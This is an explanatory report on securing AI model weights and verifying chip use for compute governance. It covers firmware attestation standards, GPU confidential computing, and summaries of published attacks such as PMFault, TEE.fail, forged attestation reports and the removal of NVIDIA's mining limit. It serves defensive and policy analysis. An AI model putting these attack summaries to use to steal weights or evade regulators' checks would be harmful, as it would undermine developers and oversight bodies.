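The key server then becomes a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both the encrypted weights and the key server in its cloud account. Someone who gains administrator access to that account could change the rule about who may decrypt the weights, then decrypt them without attacking any firmware. A developer can reduce this risk by running its own key server, or by keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key created and stored inside the protected area.

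A machine can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA warned that H100-generation GPUs with repaired memory channels might fail under several driver versions, because the repair had changed the hardware configuration. It advised customers to upgrade the driver and, until then, to use its notice to reassure their security teams. A regulator who relied on attestation would need a way to tell such failures from cheating.

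### The standards, and which of them cover the BMC

Attesting a whole server requires agreement on what firmware protection should achieve, how a device gets its identity, and how components exchange evidence. Separate standards cover each of these.

NIST, the US standards agency, set out the general aims in SP 800-193, which it announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). The draft version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), gave the aims as protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering a good copy. A computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, and the draft covers them broadly, including GPUs, network controllers and service processors such as BMCs. Newer specifications such as OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* build on the same three aims.

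These guidelines tell manufacturers how a machine should look after its own firmware. To convince an outsider, a device also needs an identity that depends on the firmware it is running. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, provides one. The device starts with a secret set at manufacture. Before each stage of the start-up process hands over to the next, it calculates a new secret:

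next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next stage)

HMAC is practically impossible to reverse, so a later stage cannot work out the secrets of earlier ones. Each stage derives a signing key from its secret, and the stage before it signs a certificate for that key. Changing a single byte of a stage changes its secret and therefore its key, so the verifier will not recognise the key as belonging to the approved version.

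This also limits the damage from a flaw. If an attacker exploits flawed firmware and steals its secret, the fixed release still gets a different secret because its hash is different, and the attacker cannot calculate the new secret from the old one. The stolen secret becomes useless once the verifier stops accepting the old key. The secret set at manufacture does not change, so the maker has to protect it more carefully.

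CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that uses DICE and that chipmakers can build into their products. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares datacenter designs, originally created it. Caliptra is among the first parts of a chip to start, and each piece of firmware that loads afterwards must store a measurement of the next piece in Caliptra before running it. Caliptra can store only eight of these measurements until its own firmware is running. A chip that needs more must disable attestation until the next full restart, so that no report leaves out something the chip loaded.

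The first version of Caliptra covered identity and measurement. Version 2.1, which Bryankel (2025) announced for Microsoft, is a complete security subsystem that also handles protection and recovery. Since version 2.0, Caliptra has been intended for BMCs, disk drives and power supplies as well as processors and GPUs, but it helps a BMC only once the manufacturer builds it into the chip.

Components use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to exchange certificates, challenges and signed measurements. SPDM can also set up an encrypted session. On the H100, the driver and the GPU use it to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

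The BMC often runs the SPDM exchange between components in a server. NVIDIA describes the exchange as being between a device and the platform's root of trust, "usually host BMC". If the BMC also evaluates the responses, an intruder who controls it can report that every component passed. It is safer for a program elsewhere to evaluate them. On NVIDIA's BlueField equipment, the remote client must supply a fresh nonce with each request, and the BMC passes back the signed measurements. A compromised BMC can withhold the measurements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the signing key.

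A component other than the BMC has to measure the BMC's own firmware. In the switch trays of its rack systems, NVIDIA uses ERoTs for the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the NVSwitches and a programmable chip. Each ERoT measures itself and the component it protects, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for both. The BMC requests the measurements, even from its own ERoT, but the ERoT signs them. If an infected BMC made up a version number, as iLOBleed did, the number would not match the signed measurements.

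| Scheme | What it provides | Does it cover the BMC? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-193 | Guidelines for protecting, checking and restoring firmware | Yes, as a service processor |
| DICE | Keys that depend on the firmware a device has loaded | Only if the BMC's chip implements it |
| SPDM | Messages that carry challenges and signed measurements | Yes; the BMC often sends the requests |
| Caliptra | An open root of trust built into a chip | Yes since version 2.0, if the manufacturer includes it |
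| NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Measurements of the GPU's firmware and state | No |
| NVIDIA's ERoT measurements for switch trays | Measurements of the BMC and other components | Yes |

A GPU can therefore pass attestation in a server whose BMC is infected. Verifying that the BMC is clean requires a separate check, which works only if the BMC has a root of trust that supports attestation.

### How GPU confidential computing treats the BMC

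NVIDIA's design does not rely on an uncompromised BMC to keep weights secret while they are in use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the protected area. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the host's operating system, its start-up firmware and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. The attacker may also change GPU settings through the BMC, install firmware on the GPU, move the GPU between virtual machines or unplug it.

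The protected area consists of the GPU and a virtual machine on the host's processor. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key, so the hypervisor and the server's administrators cannot read it. Software in the virtual machine attests the GPU, and everything that then passes between the two over the server's internal connections must be encrypted or signed.

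The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. A firewall there keeps the host out of the protected part of the GPU's memory and hides most of its control registers, the addresses through which software reads and changes the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register addresses from the host. About 8% returned data in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those 1,042 are for.

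This takes away most of what makes a BMC useful to a weight thief:

- If an attacker uses the BMC to start the host from a different disk, the different software produces different measurements and the key server refuses the key.
- On some servers the BMC can read the host's memory, but the virtual machine's memory is encrypted.
- An intruder can try to install altered GPU firmware through the BMC, but secure boot rejects it.
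- Switching off confidential mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, and the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

These protections do not stop anyone from turning the machine off. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can interrupt the service at will, and a BMC gives the same power. A developer would lose work in an interruption, but the weights would stay secret. If a regulator depends on regular reports from the chips, the owner can always create a gap in those reports.

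Configuration is a more serious weakness because it can expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud providers' administrators can usually shut down, copy or reconfigure a customer's services, including their security policies. If one of those policies decides who gets the decryption key, an administrator can bypass the protected area by changing it. A careless setting can also expose the key. For example, a key server that accepts a protected area running in debug mode would release the key to a program that an attacker can observe.

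NVIDIA's threat model also leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to read its memory directly. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic, summarising RAND, list protection against physical attack as a requirement for SL4 and SL5. Those levels are meant to stop attackers such as state agencies, which could afford to ruin many chips for one success, so a developer could not reach SL4 just by switching on NVIDIA's confidential mode.

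The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. The virtual machine holds the weights before they go to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine defeats both protections. Intel describes the CPU's protected area as the part that establishes trust in the GPU. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of this area, and the GPU's attestation report would not show such a flaw.

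Another limit of the system that Gu and colleagues tested was that its confidential mode worked with only one GPU at a time, although the server had eight H100s. NVIDIA has since added support for several GPUs. Large models need many GPUs working together, but the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly excludes the security of the links between GPUs.

### Three versions of the same firmware

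An example shows what the checks can and cannot catch. Suppose that a manufacturer released version 1 of a device's firmware, found a serious flaw in it, and fixed the flaw in version 2. An attacker has altered a copy of version 2 without changing its version number. The owner of some model weights will release the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation.

| Check | Version 2 (current) | Version 1 (signed, known flaw) | Altered version 2 |
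|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot: did the manufacturer sign it? | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Rollback protection: is the version at or above the chip's minimum? | Pass | Fails only if the minimum has been raised | Pass |
| Is the report fresh and signed by a genuine device? | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the firmware runs at all |
| Do the hashes match the reference values for that version? | Pass | Pass | Fail |
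| Are those reference values still valid? | Pass | Fails only if the manufacturer has revoked them | Pass |
| Does the version meet the verifier's own minimum? | Pass | Fails only if the verifier sets one | Pass |

The altered firmware must pass two independent checks. Secure boot should stop it from running, so the machine normally produces no attestation report. If the device lacks secure boot, or the attacker has bypassed it, the altered firmware runs but its hash does not match the expected value. To get the key, the attacker would also have to compromise the component that takes the measurements or steal a key that signs the reports.

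Version 1 is harder to stop because the manufacturer signed it and the device reports it accurately. NVIDIA's verifier looks up the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so version 1 matches its own reference values.

A verifier rejects version 1 only if someone has decided that it is no longer acceptable. The manufacturer can use rollback protection. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists no supported way back to release 1.7.1 or earlier once an H100-generation board used for confidential computing has release 1.8.0. As with offline licensing, this has no effect until the owner updates. The manufacturer can also revoke version 1's reference values, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to stop using a driver or firmware version when this happens. NVIDIA also has a "hold" status, which produces a warning, and the weights' owner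 then has to decide whether to refuse. Finally, the weights' owner can set the verifier to accept nothing below version 2.

The last option works only if somebody keeps the list up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same problem for the software that runs inside the protected area. A developer may retire a version of that software because of a flaw but forget to remove it from the key server's list. Attackers can then start the retired version, receive the key through the normal process and use the flaw to take the weights.

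Under a compute-governance rule, an owner who benefits from a flaw in old firmware will not set a minimum version, so the regulator has to set one or persuade the manufacturer to revoke the old release.

### Flaws that attackers exploit after start-up

Even version 2 may have an unreported flaw, such as a memory overflow like the one NVIDIA's researchers found in AMI's login code. The device could start normally, measure version 2 and pass every check. An hour later, the attacker could exploit the flaw and run their own program in the device's memory without changing the firmware on the storage chip.

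If the verifier now sends another challenge, the device returns a new report with the new nonce and a valid signature, but the hash is still the one from start-up. The nonce proves that the device signed the report just now, but not when it took the measurement. That measurement never included the altered memory.

Restarting the device removes the attacker's program, because the device reloads its firmware from storage. The flaw remains, so the attacker can return. Frequent restarts would shorten each intrusion but also interrupt the device's work.

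NVIDIA narrows this gap by including some of the GPU's running state in its measurements. Switching the GPU into an unapproved mode might therefore cause a mismatch, but only running extra code might not. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra instead keeps the device's root keys in a hardware vault that firmware can't read. For the most valuable secrets, its threat model assumes that the attacker already controls all the chip's changeable firmware, including Caliptra's. An intruder who takes over the firmware should not be able to copy the device's identity and use it elsewhere, though the device they control may still produce valid reports.

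Attestation removes some of the firmware routes an attacker could use to steal model weights, but firmware flaws still need to be fixed quickly. It is most useful against implants written to storage, such as iLOBleed, and least useful against an intruder whose code stays in memory only briefly while it copies data.

### The holders of the signing keys

NVIDIA alone certifies which of its GPUs are genuine, signs the firmware they will run, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. If it signed firmware with a hidden function and published matching reference values, the firmware would pass every check in the table. NVIDIA could also certify a key held outside any GPU, which would let software produce reports for a chip that did not exist. There is no sign that NVIDIA has done either, but a verifier could not tell from the reports.

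Customers still depend on NVIDIA if they use a different verifier. Intel's attestation service can check GPU reports on Intel's own systems, but it gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. The local verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* also gets them from NVIDIA, although the customer runs the comparison. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a version for networks without an internet connection, which stores this information on the customer's premises but requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

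Signing keys can also leak. After hackers stole about a terabyte of data from NVIDIA in 2022, attackers used two stolen code-signing certificates to make malware look genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. They did not sign GPU firmware, so the theft did not undermine attestation, but it shows that a chip company can lose signing keys and that an expired key is harmless only if the software checking it enforces the expiry date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of an attestation signing key, which would let an attacker forge reports, among the risks that remain even if a developer builds its own system correctly.

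Caliptra gives the buyer of a chip some protection from its maker. The vendor and the owner must both sign firmware, so neither can install new firmware alone. The owner can also add random data to the chip on delivery, which gives it a new identity. If the owner records this identity safely, someone who had copied the factory secret earlier could not impersonate the chip under it.

These features are designed to protect the owner, but in compute governance the owner may be the one cheating. The owner could then refuse to sign a regulator's update, though they could not install their own firmware without the vendor. If the regulator held the second key instead, the vendor and the regulator would both have to approve each release.

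When attestation is used between rival states, the vendor may side with its own government. Even routine checks could cause objections. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects users' internet addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which a government might not want an American company to have.

Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open-source designs for secure boot and confidential computing that experts on every side can examine. They also want chipmakers to adopt those designs in leading AI chips. Caliptra is a partial precedent. The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed it for Microsoft in August and September 2023 under an Open Compute Project programme for outside reviews.

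Reviewing a published design does not prove that a factory built the chip to match it. The Caliptra specification leaves manufacturing and physical countermeasures to the companies that use it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose scanning a finished chip's layout and comparing it with the published design, which they treat as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of chips that a state planning to cheat could not predict.

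## Experiments that tested attestation and confidential computing

Confidential computing is supposed to keep model weights secret even if someone takes over the BMC, and attestation is supposed to reveal altered firmware. Researchers have defeated both in laboratories. Only one of these attacks, PMFault (2023), went through management firmware. The others exploited processor or accelerator firmware or weaknesses in the hardware itself, so a secure BMC would not have prevented them.

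### Management firmware and the processor's voltage

A server's main processor gets its power from a voltage regulator on the board, and on some boards the BMC can send commands to that regulator. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that an attacker could use this connection to defeat SGX, an older Intel form of confidential computing that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

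The two University of Birmingham researchers mainly used an 11th-generation Supermicro board with an Intel Xeon processor. The attacker needed either administrator rights on the host or network access to the BMC. An attacker with administrator rights on the host did not need the BMC's password, and neither route required physical access.

If the voltage drops slightly too low, a processor keeps running but makes occasional arithmetic mistakes. A mistake during the calculation of a digital signature can reveal the private key. Chen and Oswald ran 253 trials in about nine hours on a test program inside the protected area. They caused a mistake in 194 trials and recovered the program's key in 66 (26%), an average of less than nine minutes per key.

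Intel had already blocked an earlier version of this attack, which lowered the voltage through a control inside the processor. Intel disabled that control and let remote verifiers confirm through attestation that it was off. PMFault bypassed the fix by using the voltage regulator on the motherboard instead. SGX attestation does not cover the BMC, so a verifier would have received a normal report during the attack.

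Chen and Oswald permanently destroyed two processors by raising the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the specified maximum of 1.52. On an ASRock board, they could also cut the processor's power so that an administrator had to go to the machine to restore it.

Chen and Oswald reported the problem to Supermicro and Intel in April 2022. Supermicro acknowledged it and looked into fixes for its 11th-generation boards. Its 12th generation already had signed BMC firmware and a filter on commands to the regulator, and the researchers found that a board of that generation resisted the attack. Intel found its own server boards unaffected and did not comment on the consequences for SGX.

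PMFault is the clearest experimental support for the claim that BMC security matters even under confidential computing, because the protected area relied on a part of the board that attestation did not cover. The evidence is narrow, though, because Chen and Oswald examined only five boards, none with a GPU in use, and the processor they attacked is several generations old. They did not test the newer systems that protect whole virtual machines, which NVIDIA's GPUs require for confidential computing.

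Chen and Oswald doubt that signed BMC firmware alone would prevent the destructive version of the attack, since an attacker might find another way to reach the voltage regulator. They recommend regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware. They also warn that plug-in cards can share the same wiring, although the motherboard they tested leaves that connection off by default.

### Flaws in processor firmware

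Microcode is the lowest layer of a processor's firmware and defines how the chip carries out its instructions. AMD can update it after sale, and its processors are meant to load only updates that AMD has signed. Google's security team found that the signature check used an insecure hash function, which let an attacker write microcode that passed as AMD's. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) republishes Google's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2024-56161.

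An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside the protected virtual machine, to exploit the flaw. Confidential computing is designed to withstand an attacker with those rights. Google demonstrated the flaw on a server processor and a laptop processor by making the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. The altered instruction also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it and the published demonstration could not harm real customers.

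AMD scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that it could remove the protection from a confidential virtual machine. Google had reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. The companies planned to disclose the flaw on 3 February 2025, but the patch appeared about two weeks early in an Asus motherboard update. In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5, its newest processor generation, to the list of affected products.

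As with other firmware fixes, owners have to wait for an update from their server's maker. Operating system updates cannot fully solve the problem, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

AMD's attestation reports include the firmware versions, so a key server can refuse an unpatched machine. This check works only if attackers can't obtain the processor's signing secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a seed for the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD ties these keys to firmware versions, but someone with the seed could derive the key for a patched version and use it to sign a report on an unpatched machine.

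Attestation can also leave out code that the host supplies. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the virtual machine runs. An attack called BadAML used these programs to read and change memory that was supposed to be private. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which builds on confidential computing, reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with AMD's protection. Intel's system can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly.

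### Tests on accelerators

Gu and colleagues examined what a hostile host could learn or change while a protected virtual machine exchanged data with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They studied six kinds of data transfer and did not break the GPU's firmware.

NVIDIA's system encrypted the contents of commands sent to the GPU but left much of the surrounding information readable. The host could follow each command's progress and, by changing the exposed fields, reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of large transfers revealed their size. The driver's commands to erase GPU memory were signed but not encrypted, and the signal confirming the erasure was unprotected.

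Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommend encrypting the surrounding information and disguising the timing. None of the leaks they describe exposes the weights, but they could learn least about the transfers that carry the weights, because these go through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. They reason that CUDA must encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU, but they could not confirm it.

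NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, extends the protection to groups of GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), encryption also covers the links between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested the B300 GPUs used in the DGX B300, reports that a customer can check that each GPU is in confidential mode but cannot yet get attestation evidence for the software that manages the NVSwitches, its settings or the routes it sets up. The host manages this network, and several customers may share it. Encryption should limit what an operator could learn by changing the routes, but the customer still has to trust the operator's configuration.

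Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, lack even a signature check on their firmware. The host's operating system loads this firmware onto a small controller that schedules work and can reach protected memory. Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, describes MOLE, an attack in which an intruder with full control of that operating system replaces the firmware. The altered firmware copied data out of protected memory at more than 40 MB a second and could change an AI model's answers without any outward sign.

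MOLE defeated research designs for confidential computing on Mali GPUs, which focused on isolating memory and assumed that the firmware was genuine. Hasan proposes that the device's most privileged software should check the firmware's signature and version, then lock the firmware in memory. In a software simulation of the start-up process, this blocked altered firmware and added 1.34 milliseconds, but the defence remains untested on a real GPU.

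NVIDIA's H100 already checks firmware signatures, so the MOLE attack does not apply to it. The attack matters more for a regulator who wants one rule to cover many kinds of accelerator, since the rule would be weakest on chips that accept unsigned firmware.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that needs no flaw in firmware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a device between a server's memory and its processor to record the encrypted traffic. The researchers built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

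The weakness is that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out a secret. Chuang and colleagues blame a design compromise. Intel's earlier system for ordinary computers avoided the problem but could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up that safeguard to support up to 1 TB.

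The team extracted the key used to authenticate a processor's attestation reports, on an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign reports for machines with no protection. They also recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the host's software.

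The researchers also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. An AI application then passed the check while running without protection. They did not need a key from the GPU because its report was genuine, and a forged Intel report hid where it came from.

Intel (2025) describes two related attacks on SGX. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, similarly recorded encrypted memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that could also change the traffic, which gave the attackers full access to protected memory.

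Some hardware weaknesses can be exploited without opening the server. In Rowhammer attacks, a program reads certain parts of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to gain extra privileges on GPUs. In August 2026, an attack called GPUThor defeated the error correction on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and gave the attacker full control of the host, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA had recommended error correction as a defence against Rowhammer for a year, according to Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026).

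GPUThor weakens the assumption that only someone with tools and physical access can exploit faulty hardware. It does not show that a rented AI server is open to the same attack, because the A6000 uses a different kind of memory from the H100 and has no confidential mode.

### Where the machine is

TEE.fail worked partly because attestation identifies a kind of machine and its software but doesn't prove who holds the machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related problem in attested connections, which combine attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection,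 and none prevented this.

The flaw CVE-2026-33697 affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems. The group that writes the relevant internet standard is adding mathematical verification to its process.

Chuang and colleagues report that users of confidential computing have begun to check where a machine is or to accept only processors they know are in secure buildings. According to the Ritual essay, Google did not sign any statement tying its cloud's Intel-protected machines to its own datacenters. Anyone could run Google's published start-up firmware elsewhere, and the attestation report would look the same. Intel has published a standard that lets an operator sign for the processors it owns, but the software for it had not been released when the essay appeared.

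| Attack | What it exploited | Access needed | Could an attestation report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMFault (Chen and Oswald) | BMC's control over the processor's voltage | Administrator on the host, or access to the BMC | No; SGX attestation does not cover the BMC |
| AMD microcode flaw (Google) | Weak signature check | Administrator on the host | A report shows whether the machine has the fix |
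| Milan key seed (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) | Secret behind the attestation keys | Software only | No; the attacker could sign a false report |
| MOLE (Hasan) | Unsigned accelerator firmware | Full rights over the operating system | No; the designs did not attest this firmware |
| TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) | Memory encryption | Physical access and control of the host | No; the attacker could sign a false report |

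### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute that TEE.fail works, but they say their products were never meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so existing processors will remain vulnerable.

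The reply is reasonable when the thief has to get into somebody else's datacenter, because a device can't be attached to the memory over the internet. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's datacenters, and calls physical attacks "loud" because several people would have to know about them. An insider is a greater danger, since the essay estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

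However, the thief may not need physical access to the developer's servers. TEE.fail lets attackers extract an attestation key from a server they own and use it to sign false attestation reports. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, it could send the decryption key to the thief's machine. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key server. The developer can prevent this attack by accepting only a list of its own processors, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. The vendors' position therefore leaves customers to deal with a remote threat.

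Guards and cameras don't prevent the attack when the owner is trying to evade a rule, because the owner controls them and can easily afford the $1,000 it costs. A regulator can't rely on the operator's statement about where its processors are either, because the operator is the suspect. The regulator would be relying on attestation to stop an attack that the manufacturers exclude from their threat models.

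Petrie and Aarne write that firmware protected by secure boot is "not completely resistant to physical attacks", which is one reason for their interest in sealed enclosures. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommends attestation built into chips as a way to govern openly available models, but also cites a US case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. Buyers of smuggled chips have already broken one rule, and inspectors are unlikely to look where they keep the hardware.

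TEE.fail does not defeat every proposed mechanism. An offline licence, for example, depends on the GPU's own secure boot and licence check, and the experiment broke neither. TEE.fail more directly threatens systems that rely on signed records from both the GPU and the host's processor, because an owner could forge the processor's records.

### From one machine to thousands

The researchers ran these experiments on a few machines of their own, so they could crash a server, restart it and try again without an operator noticing. In PMFault's trials, a script pressed the power button after each crash. The same series of crashes in a company's datacenter might well lead to an investigation, but the experiment could not measure how likely that was.

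An attacker may need to succeed on only one server to steal model weights, while an owner who wants to train a forbidden model has to deceive the verifier about many machines for weeks or months.

Someone who had written altered microcode for one AMD server could load it on others of the same model until they were patched. TEE.fail takes physical work, but a key extracted from one processor can sign any number of false attestation reports. Intel's reports include an identifier for the processor, so a verifier with a register of machines could notice if one processor appeared to be in hundreds of servers.

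The owner might then extract a key from every processor. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 processors would take 250 hours, about six weeks of full-time work for one person. That estimate assumes every attempt goes as well as it did in the laboratory, and excludes the time needed to open and reassemble the servers. Nobody has published a test of whether a team could do this across a datacenter, or whether inspectors or the owner's staff would find out.

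## Usage limits already built into chips

Laboratory attacks show what skilled researchers can do to a few of their own machines. Chips sold with built-in limits provide another kind of evidence, because many owners had a reason to remove the limit and plenty of time to try. NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining lasted about 15 months before outsiders removed it completely. Schemes in which customers pay to switch on parts of a processor have held up better, largely because those customers have less to gain from cheating and more to lose. Chip location checks, which the US Congress may soon require, are too new to have a comparable record.

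### NVIDIA's limit on mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of NVIDIA's gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. A company spokesman said that owners could not remove the limit because the chip, its firmware and its driver (the host software that operates the card) checked one another.

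NVIDIA accidentally lifted the limit less than a month later. In mid-March it released a test driver for software developers, which contained internal code that restored full mining speed on some machines. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but owners had already saved copies. Nobody had to defeat a security check, because the driver came from NVIDIA.

In May 2021, NVIDIA extended the limit to new units of three faster cards. By autumn, mining software developers had found ways to reach about 70% of a limited card's full speed.

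In February 2022, the group Lapsus$ carried out the data theft that exposed NVIDIA's old signing certificates. The group demanded that NVIDIA remove the mining limit and threatened to publish more of the stolen files. NVIDIA kept the limit. In May, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped. The limit became pointless in September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

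The limit slowed miners down for a while, but once one group worked out how to remove it, any owner could do the same by installing a program. A limit on AI chips would have to last longer, since datacenters use their chips for years.

### Features that customers pay to switch on

IBM has long sold mainframes that contain more processors than the customer has paid for, and it activates the extra ones for a fee. Intel On Demand, introduced with Intel's 2023 server processors, similarly lets customers pay to activate specialised circuits that speed up tasks such as encryption and compression. The customer buys a licence for a particular processor and loads it onto the chip. Technically this resembles offline licensing, except that a processor without the licence still works and lacks only the extra features.

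There is no well-known case of customers switching on these features without paying. This may be partly because the technical lock is good, but it probably has more to do with the customers' situation. A miner could earn much more from a card by removing NVIDIA's limit, had no contract with NVIDIA about how to use it, and ran little risk of anyone checking. A bank that unlocked part of its mainframe would save a fee, but it would be breaking a limit it agreed to when it bought the machine. Its own staff could report it, and it could face a lawsuit and lose the support that keeps the machine running.

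Paid activation has had less success with consumers. In 2010, Intel tried selling a $50 upgrade that unlocked part of a cheap desktop processor, but it dropped the scheme in response to complaints rather than a security failure.

Contracts alone have a weaker record than technical locks. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming cards and connected them to train AI, which violated the company's terms of service. They suggest that chip companies might therefore have their own commercial reasons to want usage monitoring.

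An AI company that operates openly and needs NVIDIA's next generation of chips is like the bank. A buyer of smuggled chips is more like the miner, with much to gain and no contract or support to lose.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the most widely used tool for checking where AI chips are, although NVIDIA first presented it, in December 2025, as an optional service to help datacenter operators monitor the health of their GPUs. The customer installs a software agent on each server's host, which sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to a service that NVIDIA runs. The agent can read the GPU's settings but can't change them.

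Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It uses attestation to confirm each chip's identity, daily or on request. According to NVIDIA, this works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 and H200, which smugglers have also moved, can send monitoring data but not this proof of identity.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool locates a chip using data from the server and the delay in its communications. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a request within one millisecond, it must be within 150 km of the server that sent the request, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner can slow the answer down to make the chip look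 farther away, but can't speed it up.

This method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but not one datacenter from its neighbour. The check also depends on the answer coming from the chip in question, so the chip's signing key has to stay secret. Voltgrid News cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

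This depends on the host, where the agent runs, and not on the BMC. The owner controls the host and can stop the agent, and a smuggler would not install it. A missing report is informative only if someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting and investigates the ones that don't.

NVIDIA has gradually made the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. NVIDIA did not give a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for refusing. Other customers can still choose whether to use the tool.

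NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The company has not said how many GPUs it has sold, but Baker and colleagues assumed four million H100s alone when they estimated the cost of replacing insecure chips.

### The Chip Security Act and the export rules

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill that would require tracking of exported AI chips and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced later that month, focused on chip location. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) linked it to reports that restricted chips were still reaching China.

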